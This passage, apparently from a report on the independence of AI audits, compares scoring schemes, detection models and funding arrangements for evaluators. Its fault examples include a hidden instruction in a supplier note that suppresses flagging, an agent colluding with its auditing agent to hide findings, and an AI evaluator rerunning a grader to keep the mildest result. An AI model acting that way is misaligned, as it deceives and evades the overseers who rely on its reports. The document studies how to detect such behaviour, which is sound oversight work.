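6. Have a named person reach the conclusion, with authority to withhold it.
7. Report the conclusion with the three marks, the grade and the minimum marks for a system of that risk level.

An outsider should be able to check each step, for example by regrading a sample of the records or repeating some of the tests. AI can gather evidence and suggest what to investigate, but it can't sign the opinion. In the final step, evaluators should also report their false-alarm rate, if anyone has measured it.

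When the evaluator is an AI agent, the first four steps apply to it too, so the bank's committee would need to know whether anyone could edit the grading model's records. Otherwise the evaluator could run the grader five times and keep only the mildest result.

Publishing all three marks can reveal problems that a checklist misses. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026 for public bodies, includes testing by external experts and preserving records. An audit would get a grade of 0 if the experts used the system's own model family and the operator could rewrite the logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a team could still record both safeguards as in place.

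### The case for the lowest mark

Independence should be scored by its weakest part, because an average lets a high mark in one area make up for a low mark in another. Even a perfect evaluator can't find a fault that left no trace in the records. An evaluator with the same blind spot as the system will miss faults there even if the records are perfect. A high average also won't stop an attacker who knows the weak point from using it.

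In one evaluation of the complaints assistant, a regulator appoints an evaluator with entirely different technology, but the integrator controls the logs. The marks for P, S and E are (3,3,1). In a second evaluation, the integrator hires an outside firm that uses another vendor's model and toolchain and reads witnessed logs, which gives (2,2,2). The first has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.0. But an engineer at the integrator could delete a wrong deadline from the log, and the regulator's evaluator might never know. Scoring each evaluation by its lowest mark puts the second ahead, 2 to 1.

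*R-BED* does without a grade here. Under that framework, inadequate independence leaves the claim unresolved, however good the rest of the evidence is.

### Turning the marks into a chance of detection

Ghanem and Al-Bander test their rule with a simple model of an audit. They start with a fault that the system itself has missed, and estimate the chance that the evaluator will find and report it:

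reporting probability × catch rate × usable record.

The reporting probability is the chance that the evaluator reports a fault it has caught, and it depends on P. The catch rate is the share of the system's missed faults that the evaluator catches, and it depends mainly on S. The last term is 1 if the fault leaves a record the evaluator can use and 0 otherwise, and it depends on E and the type of fault.

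Their example is an AI agent that checks supplier invoices against orders and delivery receipts. It can go wrong in four ways:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a problem;
- a supplier sends a duplicate invoice with different payment details;
- an operator alters the agent's log afterwards;
- the agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

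The first two leave traces in ordinary logs, so they need an E of at least 1. The other two need tamper-evident records, which means an E of at least 2.

| Mark | Reporting probability (from P) | Beta factor (from S) | Catch rate (from S) | Faults with a usable record (from E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 9.9% | None |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 29.0% | The first two |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 50.9% | All four |
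| 3 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 85.9% | All four |

The catch rates follow from the beta factors and an assumed miss rate of 10% for both the system and the evaluator. With a beta factor of 0.90, the evaluator also misses about 90 of every 100 faults that the system misses, and catches roughly 10.

The catch rates have two exceptions. When S is 3, the deterministic check catches every duplicate invoice. When E is 2 or more, the witnessed log reveals every alteration to past entries, whichever model the evaluator uses.

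Ghanem and Al-Bander call these values "declared", meaning they chose them instead of measuring them in audits. Only the 0.46 is based on a measurement, the correlation among Kohli's nine judges on a labelling task. The model also leaves out any testing that the human members of the audit team do.

### What the model gives for different audits

The table shows the chance that each audit reports a fault the agent missed.

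| Audit | (P,S,E) | Grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Altered log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | (1,0,1) | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | (2,0,2) | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | (1,3,3) | 1 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
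| Regulator's evaluator, different components, provider's logs | (3,3,1) | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, different vendor and toolchain, witnessed logs | (2,2,2) | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% | 45.8% |
| External firm, different components, attested records | (2,3,3) | 2 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

Many companies would consider the arrangement in the first row respectable. A real audit team uses a second AI agent to repeat the first agent's work from the provider's logs. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first missed, and the team reports 60% of those, so only 5.9% reach the reader. The worst case is zero, because the last two faults leave no usable record.

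Hiring an external firm that uses the same model family raises the chance of detecting the first two faults only from 5.9% to 8.9%. An internal team with different components and attested records reaches at least 51.6% on every fault, nearly six times the external firm's worst case. So, if the declared values are roughly right, a company that can make only one improvement should change the evaluator's technology rather than hire an external firm.

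The regulator's evaluator has the highest chance in the table of detecting each of the first two faults, but no chance of detecting the other two. Its average chance of detection across the four faults is 46.5%. This average doesn't show that anyone able to edit the logs could avoid detection every time.

### Scoring the bank's evaluation

The figures below come from applying Ghanem and Al-Bander's marks and declared values to the bank, which is not one of their cases. The assistant can fail in similar ways. A customer's complaint may contain a hidden instruction, the assistant may miscount the months to the ombudsman deadline, an engineer may rewrite the log, or the assistant and the grading model may coordinate.

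The integrator hired the evaluator, so P is 2. The grading model is from the same model family as the assistant and receives everything through the integrator's software, so S is 0. The logs belong to the integrator, so E is 1. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | (P,S,E) | Grade | First two faults | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2,0,1) | 0 | 8.9% | 0% |
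| A grading model from another vendor, still behind the integrator's connector | (2,1,1) | 1 | 26.1% | 0% |
| An independent connector and toolchain | (2,2,1) | 1 | 45.8% | 0% |
| Witnessed logs | (2,2,2) | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% |

At the start, the evaluator would report about 9 in 100 of the hidden instructions and wrong deadlines that the assistant had missed. A new grading model nearly triples that rate. The independent connector adds almost 20 percentage points, but the grade stays the same because E is still 1. Witnessed logs then raise both the grade and the worst case, but don't help with the first two faults.

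If the evaluator fixed the logs first instead, the marks would be (2,0,2). The worst case would rise from 0% to 8.9%, but the grade would stay at 0, so the committee would see no improvement if it looked only at the grade.

The third row also depends on the integrator's cooperation. If the integrator won't identify the assistant's model and tools, S can't exceed 1 whatever the evaluator buys, and the estimate stays at 26.1%.

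It is unclear whether having the bank hire the evaluator would earn a 3, because the protocol's examples of third parties are regulators, certification bodies and insurers, not buyers with a contractual right of access. A 3 would raise the first-row figure only from 8.9% to 9.9%.

From (2,2,2), the bank could either ask a regulator to appoint the evaluator or add models from other vendors and a program that recalculates every deadline. The worst case would be 50.9% with the regulator and 77.3% with the added models and program. Either change would leave the grade at 2, so the committee needs all three marks to choose between them.

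The protocol also gives no credit for the bank's own copy of the replies it delivers. The integrator can't alter that copy, but a record scores 2 only if it is signed and entered in a witnessed log.

### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating any of these percentages as an expected detection rate for a real audit. The internal team's 5.9% could be as low as 2.0% or as high as 15.7% if the same-family beta factor is between 0.80 and 0.95 and the reporting probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. Varying only the beta factor over that range would put the bank's starting figure between 4.5% and 17.6%.

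The zeros in the worst-case column follow from the assumption that some faults leave no trace in an ordinary log, and they don't depend on those values. An experienced human auditor might still notice that a log looked wrong, or hear about the alteration from an employee, but the model leaves out both possibilities.

The reporting probability of 0.9 for a hired firm looks high compared with the evidence from Gujarat, where the plants' own auditors would have had a P of 2. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59% did, so the auditors reported at most about 12% of the breaches.

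That 12% can't simply replace the 0.9, because it also reflects readings that auditors never took. This is also a problem for the model, which assumes that pay and appointment affect only what an evaluator reports. In Gujarat they probably also affected how hard auditors looked. If the bank's evaluator reported only 12% of the faults it caught, the 45.8% in the table's last row would fall to 6.1%. Having a regulator appoint the evaluator would then raise it to 50.9%, and P would be the most important of the three marks.

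The reporting probability for hired AI evaluators may be far above 12%. Until someone measures it, the bank has little reason to conclude that changing the grading model matters more than changing who pays.

The values for an S of 3 are also doubtful. A deterministic check can settle whether an invoice is a duplicate, but it can't detect a hidden instruction. For hidden instructions, the values depend on different vendors' models making almost unrelated errors, with a beta factor of 0.05. Kohli and Hossain's team measured correlations of around 0.4 between vendors, which suggests that this is too optimistic. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also tried the value for an S of 2 on the faults that the check doesn't settle. The result for the external firm with marks of (2,3,3) then fell from 77.3% to 45.8% in the worst case, and the result for the internal team with (1,3,3) from 51.6% to 30.6%.

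### Whether the minimum is the best rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated the results for all 64 combinations of marks and compared several rules for combining the marks. They first measured how well each rule ranked the audits by their worst case, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The product of the three marks scored 0.71, the minimum 0.69 and the average 0.68, so the minimum has no real advantage here. The product does well partly because the model multiplies its terms.

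The average does much worse on a second test, which compares each score with the worst-case result after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Combinations it overrates | Combinations it underrates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |

In the first version of the paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander argued for the minimum because it rarely overrates an audit. In the November version, they no longer consider that reason sufficient, since any pessimistic rule would also rarely overrate audits. For example, a rule that gave zero to every audit without three perfect marks would never overrate one. They now defend the minimum mainly because one strong mark can't hide a weak one and because the grade is easy to read. They add that, among the rules that rarely overrate audits, the minimum underrates the fewest combinations of marks.

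The product can also be misleading. It is 9 for both (1,3,3) and (3,3,1), although the worst case is 51.6% for the first and zero for the second. It is only 8 for (2,2,2), where the worst case is 45.8%.

The minimum can't distinguish (1,3,3) from (3,3,1) either, since both have a grade of 1. Combinations with that grade have worst cases ranging from 0% to 51.6%. Among pairs of combinations with different grades, the one with the higher grade has the better worst case 70.5% of the time. The worst cases are equal in 24.2% of pairs, nearly always because both are zero, and the higher grade has the worse result in 5.4%. In one such pair, the regulator's evaluator with ordinary logs has a grade of 1 and a worst case of zero, while the external firm with the assistant's model family and witnessed logs has a grade of 0 and a worst case of 8.9%.

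These comparisons also depend on how the model treats self-review, because it gives an evaluator with a P of 0 no chance of reporting anything. When Ghanem and Al-Bander raised that chance to 0.2, the average ranked the worst cases better than the minimum did (0.68 to 0.58), and the number of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 62 to 134. Some teams report faults in their own products, so 0.2 seems at least as realistic as zero.

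Taking a minimum also assumes that a 2 means the same for P, S and E, but nothing in the protocol ensures this. If someone added a level to P for review by a colleague on the same team, review by a second team would score 2 instead of 1. An internal audit marked (1,2,2) would then be marked (2,2,2), and its grade would rise from 1 to 2 even though the audit had not changed.

### Minimum marks for riskier systems

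The minimum marks that the protocol requires before an organisation relies on an audit have the same problem. A high-risk system needs at least (2,2,2), and a safety-critical one needs at least (3,2,3). In the model, an internal team with marks of (1,3,3) fails the high-risk requirement but has a better worst case than an audit that just meets it, 51.6% against 45.8%. An audit with marks of (2,3,2) fails the safety-critical requirement but reaches 77.3%, while one that just meets it reaches 50.9%.

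Both anomalies come from the optimistic beta factor of 0.05. Under the more cautious assumption, the internal team's worst case is 30.6% and the (2,3,2) audit's is 45.8%, so neither does better than the requirement it fails. The requirements may therefore be more sensible than the main results suggest, but Ghanem and Al-Bander regard them as placeholders until someone measures how real audits perform.

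Attested records do not change any of these results, since none of the four faults requires an E of 3. Attestation is meant to prevent anyone from fabricating records before they enter the log. If fabrication is counted as a fifth fault, every audit with an E of 2 or less has a worst case of zero. The bank's final arrangement, marked (2,2,2), would then not protect against an integrator willing to fabricate entries.

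### The missing price of false alarms

An evaluator that flagged every reply would catch every fault. The model counts only missed faults, so it would rate that evaluator highly even though the bank would have to check thousands of correct replies by hand.

A second check can even raise the error rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Taiko Toeda of what happens when two checks miss the same faults. Suppose a first check passes 1,000 replies, of which 10 are wrong. The second check misses the same 10 and mistakenly rejects 99 good ones. Of the 901 replies that remain, 10 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%.

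*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both kinds of error. An Anthropic model wrote short programs, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. An evaluator model from a different vendor, which also couldn't see the hidden tests, reviewed these programs along with 150 correct ones. In a single reading, it objected seriously to 10.7% of the faulty programs. Over eight readings, it objected at least once to 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones.

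The bank can use those rates to estimate the workload roughly. If 10 of 1,000 replies were wrong, an evaluator with the eight-reading rates would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag 158 correct replies. The rates were measured on computer programs, so the figures for complaints could be very different, but a committee that knew only the catch rate would have no warning of the false alarms.

These results also test how useful S is. A stronger model from the same vendor as the programs' author caught 26.4 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the other vendor's model, which is the direction the protocol predicts. But the same-vendor model also objected to only 3.3% of the correct programs. When Dong counted minor objections too, it caught 59.1% of the faulty programs and the other vendor's model caught 34.5%. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how readily each model classifies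 a problem as serious. The two models also ran with different randomness settings, which makes the effect of the vendor harder to isolate.

The advantage of a different vendor was larger on scientific code. With a task description that focused on the step under review, the other vendor's model flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs, 46.9 percentage points more than the model that had written them. The model that had written them also raised half as many false alarms (18.0% against 36.0%), so part of this gap too may come from its flagging fewer programs in general.

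Dong's results support the combination of checks that an S of 3 requires. A program that traced every number in a scientific report to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data. It caught none of the 25 reports whose wrong result also appeared in the data file and the log, but the evaluator model flagged 23 of them.

Dong also found that false alarms are hard to count. When he read the objections to supposedly clean reports and data, some described real defects he had introduced by accident. The bank's evaluator would need to check its own "correct" examples in the same way, or it might count valid objections as false alarms by the grader.

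### Other evidence on using a different model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family and solutions from different families. They tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and the more alike the two models' solutions were, the more errors the judge accepted. This supports giving a higher mark for a different model, but not the catch rates the protocol assigns to each mark.

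*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a weaker effect. Song planted five errors in each of 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. On a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms, reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than reviews by the original model in a fresh session. Two reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from using two different models.

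Song's test may understate the value of using a different model. It used planted errors, but the mistakes that matter most to the bank are those the original model makes and then fails to notice. Song's records of the original model's reviews are also less reliable than the other records because they don't include the model's raw output.

### Outside checks of the protocol

Toeda's replication, which used the code that Ghanem and Al-Bander had published, confirms the model's arithmetic but not the declared values.

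Ghanem and Al-Bander report only one outside use, by the verification company Certisyn. Joel Hillier, who proposed the declaration of scope, is on its staff. Certisyn gave its own verification systems a 2 for both P and E. Hillier acknowledged that this was awkward, since a company that scores its own independence is reviewing its own work and has a P of 0 for that claim.

Certisyn also tested how well its tool detects four families of fault. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, but that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5%. The faults differed from those in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model and included no hidden instructions, so the test doesn't show whether audits with higher marks find more faults.

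Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment that could show this. Researchers would plant the four faults and some fabricated records in AI agents, then have evaluators with each mark for S look for them. They would estimate a separate beta factor for each type of fault and compare the results with the model's predictions. The experiment would also need panels of three or more evaluators that share the same components, to test whether adding another evaluator still helps.

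## Other scales, checklists and minimum conditions

An evaluator could score highly on P, S and E even if it had only four days for the work. Other instruments rate the conditions of a single evaluation, the depth of an audit, or a company's promises about outside checks. A good result on one instrument is weak evidence about what the others measure.

### Levels of separation and unresolved claims

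*R-BED* has four levels for the distance between the people who produce the evidence and those who build or operate the system.

| Level | Who produces the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The engineers who built the complaints assistant |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | Testers who report to the head of product |
| I2 | An independent function in the same organisation, with its own reporting line | Testers who report to a risk officer |
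| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A university team with its own funding |

The four levels have a clear place for testers who report to a risk officer, which the P mark lacked, but it is unclear where the bank's evaluator belongs, since it is an outside firm that the integrator pays. If its fee is the same whatever it finds, one reader might put it at I3. Another might object that a firm hoping for the next contract does depend on the outcome, in which case none of the levels fits. This gap is serious because so many outside evaluators work for the company they evaluate. The levels also don't cover shared models or who controls the logs.

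*R-BED* classifies each important claim about a system as supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim stays unresolved if the evidence for it is inadequate in any crucial respect, including independence. The consequences are strictest where a harm would be severe or irreversible. A customer who misses the ombudsman's deadline because of a wrong reply from the assistant may permanently lose the chance to take a complaint there, so the bank could not fully deploy the assistant while the claim about deadlines was unresolved.

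The bank could still run a pilot, but besides restricting it to a few customers, the bank would need a control outside the model that stops wrong deadlines from reaching customers, and evidence that the control works. A program that recalculates every deadline before the reply goes out might qualify.

The framework is less strict about how much independence is adequate, leaving the organisation to choose in proportion to the possible harm. For severe or irreversible harms, some evidence must come from outside the I0 team, and the person who approves the system must not also own the evaluation or the business that benefits. Testers at I1 would satisfy the rule on evidence, even though the head of product could still cut their budget.

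An invented customer-service agent that issues refunds shows how a claim changes status. Its builders try 25 times to force through a refund above the limit and never succeed. The upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% that the organisation decided beforehand to tolerate, so the claim is unresolved. After the builders add a new control, an I2 reviewer makes 60 attempts and none succeeds. The bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim is supported for that version and period. The bound fell because of the extra attempts and would have been the same if the builders had made them, so the example illustrates the rules but not the value of independence.

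### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, applies to a single evaluation by a third party. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions under four headings:

- **Access.** The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally it can also examine the model's internals. If the integrator supplied a fixed list of complaints, the evaluator could find only faults that those complaints happened to trigger.
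- **Resources.** The evaluator needs enough computing power to explore and to revise its tests, and enough time to be thorough. One odd reply about a deadline may take days to reproduce.
- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results. A client with control over presentation could move a serious finding to an appendix.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator discloses its methods. The bank's committee could then learn that the staging copy searched a tidy set of sample documents.

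An evaluator can meet these conditions with borrowed resources, even if it loses them the next day. Adan and colleagues accept that temporary access can be enough for one evaluation.

Adan and colleagues compared eight of their African projects with AEF-1. None documented all the minimum conditions, not even Sunbird and SAfriSenti, which had the highest independence in the study. Some projects may have met a condition without documenting it, and Adan and colleagues expect that few academic evaluations anywhere would do better. A list of eight failures would not show that funding limited Sunbird and SAfriSenti, while other projects also depended on a provider's permission.

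### The bank's evaluation under both

The bank's evaluator chose its own 300 complaints and could send them freely, so it had the minimum access, at least to the staging copy. It is less clear that the evaluator had enough resources, because it lost the endpoint before it could check the integrator's claim to have corrected the deadline error. It would meet the transparency condition if it disclosed the sample documents and the grading model.

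The evaluator moved its finding to an appendix without being ordered to, so on paper it met the condition on analytic autonomy. Minimum conditions can show that an evaluator was free to report a fault, but not that it used this freedom.

*R-BED* handles the same episode better because it attaches the status to the claim, regardless of where the finding appears in the report. It also treats a fix as a new claim that needs its own evidence. If the integrator merely said the problem was fixed, that claim would remain unresolved, and the committee would see that status even if nobody showed it the appendix.

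The two instruments can also give conflicting results for an evaluation that nobody has softened. In the table, the bank tolerates one wrong deadline in 1,000 replies, except in the four-day test, where it claims that the assistant never gives a wrong deadline.

| Evaluation | AEF-1's minimum conditions | Status of the claim in R-BED |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator has 20 working days, sends its own queries, controls its report and discloses its methods. It finds no errors in 300 replies | Met | Unresolved |
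| An outside evaluator has four days and confirms one wrong deadline | Probably not met | Refuted |
| The bank's own risk team, with a separate reporting line, checks 4,000 pilot replies against customers' letters and finds no errors | Not applicable, because no third party took part | Supported within stated bounds |

Good working conditions can't make up for a small sample. Even if all 300 replies are correct, the true error rate could still be about 1%, ten times what the bank tolerates. The four-day test shows that poor conditions matter much less when an evaluator finds a fault than when it finds none, because four days are enough to prove a reply wrong even though they may be far too few to clear the assistant.

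The risk team's result is the most open to dispute. A regulator might reasonably want an outsider to repeat it, since the bank has reasons to launch. But the bank shouldn't ignore 4,000 careful checks just because its own staff made them. AEF-1 is more useful for writing the evaluator's contract, and R-BED for deciding afterwards what the committee may conclude.

### Levels for the depth of an audit

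Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At higher levels, the auditor can draw conclusions about more of the company and takes less on trust. A higher level doesn't mean the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | Independence | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
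|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Most of the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to the system's internals, internal documents and interviews across the company | Accreditation, waiting periods between jobs, varied sources of income and disclosed terms | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
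| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Payment from a source other than the company, and a body that can inspect the audit | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

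Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

Under the rule on payment, an audit that the developer pays for can't exceed AAL-2, however deep it goes. Faculty's work at Anthropic would be limited to that level because Anthropic pays for it. METR expected to use its own money, but its team can't see the design of Anthropic's models, so it would also fall short of AAL-3. A reader who saw only the level couldn't tell that Faculty lacked financial independence and METR lacked access.

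The levels give less attention to shared technology. Only AAL-4 requires that audit teams have no shared dependencies, so an auditor at a lower level might grade a developer's model with another model from the same family. AAL-2 does address the substitution problem that Gao and colleagues found among hosting companies. The auditor develops statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model it tested.

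Brundage and colleagues also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is harsher than marking a claim as unresolved. A developer with damaging records might accept "unresolved" if it could still release the model, but it would have more reason to open the records if the auditor could count the refusal against it.

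### Ratings of what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates companies' safety frameworks rather than evaluations. These frameworks are published policies for managing catastrophic risks from a company's AI. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

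One criterion covers external audits. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising to have its compliance audited annually and to get outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a third-party review about once a year, although the review would cover only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.

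These scores have only a modest effect on the total. The external audit criterion belongs to risk governance, one of four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic's 49% for governance therefore contributes about 12 of its 34 points, and external audit is one of many criteria behind that 49%. The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was.

Another criterion asks whether a company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. All 12 companies scored zero.

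A company can score zero here without suppressing reports. Anthropic's zero was for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and METR has since published criticism of Anthropic and won an agreement that rules out a veto. A high score doesn't show that a good audit took place, because a company could, as Stelling and colleagues point out, promise audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

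Even when a company keeps its promise, the promise may cover less than it seems to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions, while a robustness assessment uses independent methods. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests was mainly confirmatory.

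The raters disclose a conflict of interest of their own. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then received the highest score for external audits. Accountants would call this a self-review threat. The raters publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check whether G42's 90% is justified.

### Numbers, conditions or categories

A numerical score makes comparison easy, but it can look more precise than the evidence allows. Anthropic's overall score is one point above OpenAI's, while the smallest step on any criterion is 10 points. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that reasonable raters might disagree about where a passage falls. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three of OpenAI's ratings from 25% to 50% would add about 1.2 points to its overall score and put it ahead of Anthropic.

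The choice of what to measure matters more. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. It rates a company's safety practices more broadly, so both sets of scores can be reasonable, but a buyer could not compare them directly.

A total can also hide a missing safeguard, just as an average of P, S and E can. A company could gain points for its board committee and its annual audit while reserving the right to suppress what the auditor finds. *R-BED* avoids this by not combining its 13 areas of diagnosis into a score, although it uses numbers for measured quantities such as error rates.

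Pass-or-fail conditions suit contracts, because the two sides can agree before testing that the evaluator may publish, or that it will have 20 days. They work less well for comparison. An evaluator with 19 days fails a 20-day condition, though it isn't much worse off than one with 20, and an evaluator that barely meets every condition gets the same result as one with ample time and full access. Developers may also offer no more than the minimum.

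Adan and colleagues chose descriptive categories for PAAI because they thought numerical scores would imply a precision that their qualitative evidence lacked. The categories also help distinguish cases that need different remedies. The Uhura team designed its own benchmark and mainly needed lasting access to models, while Kenya's institute also needed authority over the scoring. Both might get the same low score, but more computing credits would solve much less of the Kenyan institute's problem.

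Avoiding numbers doesn't fully remove the difficulty. PAAI describes independence as none, minimal, partial or high, which readers will treat as a four-point scale. Someone still has to decide where "minimal" ends and "partial" begins, and two projects marked "partial" may not be equally independent.

The bank would probably do best to put fixed conditions in the contract, have the report describe any unmet conditions, and use numbers only for what someone has measured. The committee could then read that the evaluator had 12 of the promised 20 days, lost access before a retest, and found one wrong deadline in 300 replies. That takes longer to read than a score, but the committee can use each fact to decide what to do next.

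### Whether anyone has tested the instruments

An instrument is reliable only if different people who apply it to the same evaluation get similar results. *R-BED* includes a plan to test whether trained reviewers agree on a claim's status more often than they would by chance, but nobody has run the test.

Beating chance is a low bar. Suppose two reviewers each mark 80% of claims as unresolved and 20% as supported. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68% of claims (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

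*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the reviewers agreed on 80% of claims, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. A committee told only the 80% figure would think the statuses were much more reliable than they were.

Reviewers could also disagree about how many clean trials are needed. *R-BED* gives 29 as enough for a tolerance of 10%, which is correct for a one-sided 95% bound, but its refund example uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which would require 36. With 30 clean trials, two reviewers could both follow the framework and one could mark the claim as supported while the other marked it as unresolved.

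The other instruments have had some internal checking, such as the separate coding of PAAI's projects. For the ratings of safety frameworks, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. Discussion can correct mistakes, but agreement reached that way doesn't show how often a new rater working alone would give the same answer.

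Even agreement among reviewers would not be enough, because they could all give a high rating to an evaluator that fails to notice the wrong deadline. There is even less evidence on whether these tools help evaluators find faults. Kim and colleagues observe that few resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. Adan and colleagues' comparison of eight projects with AEF-1 shows that people can apply the standard, but not that evaluations that meet it find more faults. Some early audits have reached AAL-1, but Brundage and colleagues present the lists of what each level can detect as part of a proposal, not as results.

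*R-BED*'s plan does include a direct test of whether I2 or I3 evaluators find faults that a system's builders miss. That study hasn't taken place either. It would need to give both groups the same time, access and number of attempts to show whether independence makes a difference. In the refund example, the independent reviewer made more than twice as many attempts as the builders, so any extra faults the reviewer found might have come from the additional testing.

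## Funding, appointment and legal rules that protect independence

The bank's evaluator depended on the integrator for its fee, its access and any future contract. A committee that knows about these ties can give the report less weight, but an evaluator without them would be more useful. Several reforms would change who pays evaluators, who appoints them or what a company can refuse to show them. Few have been properly tried in AI, so some of the evidence comes from financial auditing.

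### Pooled funding

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require AI companies to pay in advance into a common fund. A fund administrator would use it to pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government or other authority has licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. Fees would depend on the expected workload, and companies that only use AI would start contributing as the market grew.

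An IVO would be paid at agreed milestones, such as handing over its evidence. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults would give it a reason to exaggerate them. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Under this system, an evaluator has no paying client to lose by reporting a fault. But if companies can stop contributing, it still depends on the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, start a fund to which each company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. If three companies gave $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, and the largest contributor left after a harsh report, the fund would lose half its budget. Every evaluator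 would know this beforehand. Legally requiring companies to pay would remove most of that threat.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, but each leaves some of the dependence in place.

| Arrangement | What companies' money pays for | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The board that oversees US company auditors (PCAOB) | Oversight of the auditors, through a compulsory fee | Companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves |
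| The US drug regulator (FDA) | Review of clinical trial results | Companies still run the trials |
| The UK's Financial Conduct Authority | An independent expert's review of a financial firm | The firm pays directly and sometimes appoints the expert |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Appeals against Meta's decisions on content, through an irrevocable trust | The trust needs further money from Meta |
| The International Accord on garment factories | A shared safety programme | Brands join voluntarily |

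The first two have the most secure funding because companies can't refuse to pay, but their fees cover checks on the work of auditors or drug companies, not the original tests. The garment accord and the Gujarat experiment come closer to a pool for the testing itself, although Gujarat's money came from research funds. A compulsory pool that pays for tests of the contributors' own products would therefore be fairly new.

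Paying evaluators from the fund would also leave the technical problems unsolved. An evaluator could still grade the assistant with a model from the same family and read logs that the integrator controls.

### Appointment by a third party

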